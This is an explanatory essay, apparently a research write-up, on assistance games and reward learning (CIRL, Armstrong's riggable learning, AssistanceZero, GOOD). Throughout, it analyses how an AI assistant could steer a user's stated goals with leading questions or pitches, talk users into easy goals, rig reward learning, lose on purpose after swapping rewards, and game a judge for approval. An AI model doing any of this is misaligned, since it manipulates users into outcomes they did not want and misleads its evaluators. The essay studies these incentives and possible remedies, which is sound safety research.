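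In a milder version, the user asks for a rewrite if left alone, but for a patch if the assistant first makes a persuasive pitch for one. Suppose the assistant earns 10 for satisfying someone who wants a patch and 4 for satisfying someone who wants a rewrite. Her behaviour could mean that she wants a rewrite and the pitch misleads her, in which case the assistant has no reason to make it. But it could equally mean that she wants a patch if she hears the pitch and a rewrite if she doesn't. An assistant that believes this earns 10 by making the pitch and 4 by keeping quiet.

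The robot's belief about the human's goal never changes, so its expected posterior still equals its prior. Armstrong argues that the robot chooses the human's reward in practice, even though it doesn't in theory.

The usual definition of CIRL excludes such a goal, because the reward depends only on the current state and actions. Armstrong considers rewards that can depend on the whole history. In that case, the human's behaviour doesn't determine how much each half of the goal is worth. Subtracting 7 from every outcome that follows a pitch would leave her behaviour after the pitch unchanged, but the pitch would earn 3 instead of 10, and the assistant would keep quiet. The decision therefore depends on the prior over goals that developers happened to choose.

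Designers could try to remove the pressure to steer the evidence by choosing a prior that makes both halves of a compound goal equally valuable. But they would have to recognise which goals are compounds of this kind, and Armstrong points out that "compound" isn't a natural category. Preferring simpler goals may not help either. Someone forcibly injected with heroin looks a lot like a simple machine for getting more heroin, which is a much simpler model than the actual person.

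Defenders of CIRL can reply that the human's reward exists before the robot acts, so an optimal robot treats it as a fact to discover. If the robot's model leaves out how persuasion affects what people say, the robot has no reason to persuade them. If the model includes that effect, the robot treats a request made after persuasion as weak evidence. It could still misunderstand people and act on the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't try to cause it.

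This is a good reply to the charge that an exact assistant would rig its own belief. It doesn't address the compound goal, where the assistant predicts the user perfectly and the problem is what it counts as satisfying her. One comment on Armstrong's post suggests that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation at all, since the human's state of mind isn't part of the world state that both players see. Armstrong considers the problem fundamental, but another comment calls the failings fairly minor, arguing that nobody can expect an AI to know what a person wants if she can't work it out herself.

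Sampling the goal removes this problem in simulated training, because a pitch can't change the goal the program drew. But if developers take goals from recorded conversations, some users may already have been talked into something, and a summary of such a conversation would list the patch as what the user wanted all along.

### Rigged and influenced learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong and three colleagues turn these worries into formal conditions. They define a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability, based on the complete history h of what the agent did and saw. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change:

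P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever the parent says. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who should be a banker, while being a doctor is worth only 1 to someone who should be a doctor. The child learns a fact by asking if the parents are sure to agree, but if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career.

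The researchers trained agents on this problem in a small grid, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the mother's answer counts as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it receives, with one that aims at whatever the mother would say.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Value it expects | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the other agent |
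|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (riggable) | Asks the mother, then becomes a banker | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (riggable) | Becomes a banker without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips (unriggable but influenceable) | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either career equally likely (uninfluenceable) | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

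The fault in the second row is probably the most worrying one for an assistant to have. The agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asks, its rule treats the two careers as equally likely, so the agent avoids asking. A coding assistant with the same fault would avoid any question that might commit it to the rewrite.

A riggable agent may even accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, the child in the first row still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. The paper proves that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

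An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The confusing question that users answer at random is similar because the average belief is right, yet the planner still prefers to ask it.

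The converse partly holds. For any unriggable process, the researchers can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, as long as they allow enough possible environments. But the reward functions this requires may be odd. In the coin-flip case, when both parents would say "banker", the constructed reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The mathematical equivalence therefore doesn't guarantee that the child gets sensible advice.

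An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward. If the envelope will be filled in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. A goal that the training program draws before the conversation is like the first envelope. For a real user, the paper's remedy would be to aim at what she would have asked for if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent would then gain nothing from a misleading pitch, but it would also have to disregard any good reasons it gave her for changing her mind.

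The researchers warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers who want to be able to correct an assistant's aims may have to accept some risk that it will steer the evidence.

### Which belief AssistanceZero's search uses

AssistanceZero plans with a learned belief, so it could in principle have the leading-question fault. The appendix to Laidlaw and colleagues' paper shows that its search updates this belief as it simulates the user's responses, instead of scoring every simulated turn with the belief held at the root of the search tree. The goal head makes a new prediction after each simulated turn.

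With a fixed root belief, the search would give both questions in the earlier example a value of 50%, because no imagined answer could change the assistant's belief. That would remove the incentive to steer the evidence, but also the incentive to ask anything. Updating the belief after each imagined answer gives the neutral question its correct value of 80%, but if the predictor is overconfident, the same calculation gives the leading question 95%, so it rewards false confidence as well as real information.

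Within a single turn, the effect is limited because the search values the assistant's action using the belief from before the turn. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this to reduce noise, and say that using the belief from after the user's action would give the same result in expectation. This holds only if the later beliefs average out to the earlier one. Exact Bayesian beliefs do, but the goal head and the human-action head have separate loss terms, and nothing forces them to agree.

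Suppose the current belief in some house is 50%, and the average belief after the user's next move is 77%. A block that is right only for that house then has an expected reward of 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 under the later belief and 0 under the earlier one. AssistanceZero uses the earlier belief, so it gives the block an expected reward of 0. But one imagined turn later, the belief it uses already includes the user's imagined move, so the error can still reward a plan that takes several turns.

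The value head provides another check because it learns from real rewards. If some kind of evidence regularly led to wrong blocks, the value head would learn to predict lower rewards after that evidence. The search uses this estimate only for what happens beyond the last imagined turn. But with 100 simulations spread over many possible actions, the search probably doesn't extend far ahead, so the estimate may have a large effect on which action it chooses.

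Developers could also change the search so that each simulation starts by drawing one goal from the current belief, then simulates a user with that goal and scores the whole simulation against it. The leading question would then get 60% however confident the predictor was about the answers. This requires a human model that takes the goal as an input, but AssistanceZero's human-action head takes only the history. The piKL user model does take the blueprint, but it runs its own search before every action, so using it inside another search would be slow.

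Laidlaw and colleagues don't report whether AssistanceZero ever steered its own belief. When they removed the loss term that keeps the goal head from overfitting to recent houses, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, each give or take about five points. A predictor that has memorised recent houses is probably overconfident, but they didn't measure confidence, and part of the fall could be noise. The assistant also has few ways to lead a Minecraft player. The most plausible is to place a block and treat the player's failure to break it as agreement, when she may just be busy elsewhere. The researchers could test for steering by comparing the goal head's prediction with the average of its predictions after the player's likely next moves, and by checking its calibration separately.

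Training without a planner avoids the problem. PPO would reinforce each question according to how often it actually led to success, 80% versus 60%, and the score would not depend on any predicted belief. PPO was useless in Minecraft for other reasons, but reinforcement learning on whole conversations usually works this way, and a chatbot assistance game could be trained this way too.

### When a language model ranks the possible goals

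A chatbot needs a way to form beliefs about goals that nobody has listed in advance. Ma and colleagues propose a game with changing goals, the *open-universe assistance game*, in which exact inference is intractable. Their method, GOOD, therefore uses a language model in place of Bayes' rule and a model of the human.

After each round of dialogue, the language model proposes sets of goals the user might have and removes unlikely ones. In one version of GOOD, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs and picks the one that is more likely given the conversation. A win adds two points to a set's wins, α, and a defeat adds two to its losses, β. If the model finds two sets equally likely, both get a win, and if it finds them equally unlikely, both get a loss. The method then passes on the sets for which

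α / (α + β)

is above a threshold and the variance of the corresponding beta distribution, a standard model of an unknown success rate, is below another. A separate module decides whether to act on those goals or keep talking.

The score is a win rate, which can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose three candidates have real probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the language model always picks the more likely of two candidates. The first candidate wins both its comparisons and scores 100%, although it is probably wrong. The variance doesn't correct for this, because it depends on the comparisons, not on how much the user has said. If the score were treated as a belief, it would have much the same fault as the predictor that was always 95% confident.

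Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates included rewordings of the right answer, pairwise comparison put one of them first every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for a distribution succeeded 56–63% of the time. Pairwise comparison always ranks some candidate first, even if none is right. When the candidates came from the language model and might not include the right answer, its success rate fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods.

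The researchers also tested the whole method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, with language models playing the users. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that relied on the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. Language models also did the scoring. On small subsets, their scores for the final carts and actions correlated well with those of human raters, at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot. The researchers don't claim that the method is optimal. The results suggest that keeping an explicit list of goals is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the beliefs are calibrated.

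Nobody trained GOOD to maximise a score, so it has little incentive to steer the evidence. Training it to satisfy as many goals as possible, according to its own ranking, would create that incentive. A leading question that made one goal rank clearly first would then earn a higher score than a neutral question that left three goals plausible.

Even perfect prediction wouldn't stop an assistant from talking users into easy goals, because the expected-posterior property covers only what a user wants now, not what the assistant might get her to want later. Suppose each satisfied goal earns a point and a shopper arrives with three goals. An assistant that satisfies those, then gets her to ask for candles, napkins and a cake stand and finds them too, earns six points. The process is still riggable, even though the assistant correctly predicts what she wants at every moment. Some shoppers would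 be glad of the reminder about candles, so forbidding such suggestions would make the assistant worse.

### Steering a belief and winning approval

In both evidence steering and approval-seeking, the assistant prefers a convincing answer to a good outcome. The user may not notice, because someone who has just said yes to the patch will probably be content when she gets it.

But training affects the two differently. A lie that fools the judge raises the training score, so training reinforces it. When AssistanceZero's planner overrates a leading question, the real score falls, and the goal and value heads learn from the failure. The assistant uses its mistaken belief only for planning, and that belief doesn't determine its reward. So the leading-question fault isn't by itself an approval-style incentive, and more training should reduce it if the goal is sampled and the simulated user is realistic.

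The distinction disappears if the judge also has to infer the goal from the conversation. Suppose everything is as before, except that the assistant always succeeds at patches but at only half of rewrites. The assistant does whatever the user's answer suggests, and the judge takes that answer as the user's goal.

| Question | Score from a judge that infers the goal | How often the user gets what she wanted |
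|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 60% |
| Leading | 90% | 52.5% |

The leading question now raises the score by 15 points and makes the outcome worse, and more training would make the assistant more likely to ask it. This meets the definition of an approval-style incentive, because the assistant gains by changing the judge's opinion of what the user wanted. A judge with the sampled goal would give the scores in the right-hand column, and the assistant would score higher by asking the neutral question.
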